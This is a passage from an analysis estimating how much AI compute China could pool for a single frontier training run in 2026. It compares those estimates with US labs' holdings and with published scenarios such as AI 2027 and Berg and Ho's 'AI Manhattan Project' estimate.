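The state could override such objections, so the third column assumes that it frees 60% of the suitable chips. The resulting 290,000 H100e is close to the combined size of the three known Huawei sites. Those sites probably all use 910Cs, but Wuhu is about 1,000 kilometres from the other two. The Nvidia figure for the state is the least realistic number in the table, because there is no sign that 290,000 H100e of good Nvidia chips are located near each other in China.

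How hard this would be depends partly on how one reads the ownership figures. Four companies hold perhaps a third of the stock, so officials could reach many chips through a few managers. The government already monitors most of the country's AI capacity and controls the three carriers. The carriers' holdings are also becoming more uniform. China AI Dispatch, a newsletter, reports that Huawei swept a recent carrier tender for 40,000 servers, which would contain 160,000 to 320,000 chips at four to eight per server.

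But two-thirds of the stock belongs to other owners, many of them unknown. The smuggled chips are among the best for training, and their owners have good reason to hide them. Most city computing centers are too small to add much to a large run.

Interrupting services would be a harder problem than paying for the chips. At November's Beijing rent of about $2.45 an hour, 120,000 H100e would cost roughly $700 million for 100 days and 290,000 would cost $1.7 billion, while ByteDance alone planned to spend about $30 billion on capital projects in 2026. But customers cannot easily find replacement chips while there are waiting lists. A company that gave up its best cluster could lose users to competitors, and a government that took clusters from all the companies would slow down services that many Chinese businesses use.

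### The experiments behind a final run

Besides the final training run, a developer needs chips to test designs on smaller models, prepare data and attempt runs that go wrong and are abandoned. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's training cost is for one video model, whose size they could only estimate roughly.

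A final run on 120,000 H100e for 100 days uses 12 million H100e-days. If that is 22.6% of the project, the rest of the project uses 41 million H100e-days, or about 113,000 H100e running all year. If it is 9.6%, the rest uses 113 million, or about 310,000 H100e running all year. These figures may be too high, since they assume that spending and chip time are proportional.

The preparatory work can use different chips in different places, so scattered computing centers would be useful for it. A state project could also skip some of this work by copying methods that American companies have already proved. That should let a follower spend more of its computing on final runs, as MiniMax seems to. Z.ai does not fit this pattern, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to establish whether followers generally do this. Tech Buzz China suggests 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class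 chips, or about 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, for much of a year for a project the size of Kimi K3.

American laboratories can do more of this work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 615,000, according to Epoch AI. Each had several times the central estimate of China's pool at the end of 2026. Even in the state requisition case, China's pool is less than half of what SpaceXAI had.

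### Published scenarios

According to the forecast that China would acquire 800,000 H100e in 2026, these chips could train about six models of Grok 4's size at the same time. The arithmetic works if every chip is used. Each model would get about 133,000 H100e and take roughly four months to train at 35% efficiency.

The chips China actually acquired are worse for training, because most came from Huawei and few were H200s. If we exclude the 950PRs and the small makers' chips, and assume 18% efficiency for Huawei's chips, the year's additions could train about four such models in four months. If only 35% of those chips were free, they could train one or two. Separate models can be trained at separate sites, so even six runs at once would not imply that China could do one run six times as large.

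The AI 2027 scenario has China pool its chips on a much larger scale. AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, estimates in an article defending it that China has about 15% of the world's advanced chips. The group assumes that a single national effort starts gathering chips in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027, with a target of 10% of the world total, or two-thirds of China's share. Dean goes further, with 90% of the computing that China uses going to advanced AI development by the end of 2027.

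Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well. Dean forecast 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, against Epoch AI's 20 million, and 40 million a year later, against a minimum of about 44 million. But China's in-country stock plus a million H100e abroad would still be less than 10% of that 44 million (4.4 million).

Part of the disagreement may come from the unit of measurement. A separate projection for Europe, also called *Compute Forecast*, treats an 11% share for China as plausible because Epoch AI's ownership data give 11.5% measured in gigawatts. The same data give just over 5% in H100e, which is a better guide to how large a model Chinese companies can train.

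Two-thirds of the actual stock would be about 1.9 million H100e, which would have to cover everything the national effort does. Dean assigns about 40% of a leading company's computing in 2026 to training runs, 20% to generating training data and 28% to serving customers. At that 40% share, training runs would get about 750,000 H100e, nearly twice the top of the range estimated here. Dean's method partly accounts for suitability by leaving out chips as weak as the H20, but it makes no separate deduction for incompatible chips or scattered sites.

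AI Futures Project was arguing that the United States would stay ahead even if China pooled almost everything, so it chose assumptions meant to be generous to China. They are better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. The timing already looks too early, because in December 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still making separate plans to buy Chinese chips.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, make a similar calculation for the United States. They estimate that a government project that spent the same share of national income as the Apollo program could gather 27 million H100e and complete a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. They assume 8-bit numbers, 40% efficiency and a 100-day run on every chip. Their hardware figure now seems low, because about 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States, and at that share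 the country would have more than 30 million H100e by the end of 2026.

The same assumptions would give China a run of about 1.9 × 10^28 operations, more than 40 times the result for state requisition with Huawei chips. Using all 2.8 million H100e instead of 290,000 accounts for about a factor of ten, and higher efficiency and 8-bit numbers account for roughly a factor of two each. Berg and Ho wanted to know whether money and electricity would limit an American project, so they had less reason to deduct for unsuitable or scattered chips.

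They also estimate that bringing America's chips under one organisation would by itself make the largest project four to five times bigger. ByteDance owns only 6% to 13% of China's stock, so full consolidation there would multiply its chips by 8 to 17. But the number that could work on one run would grow only about sevenfold, from 43,000 to 290,000 H100e, because many of the additional chips are the wrong type or in the wrong place.
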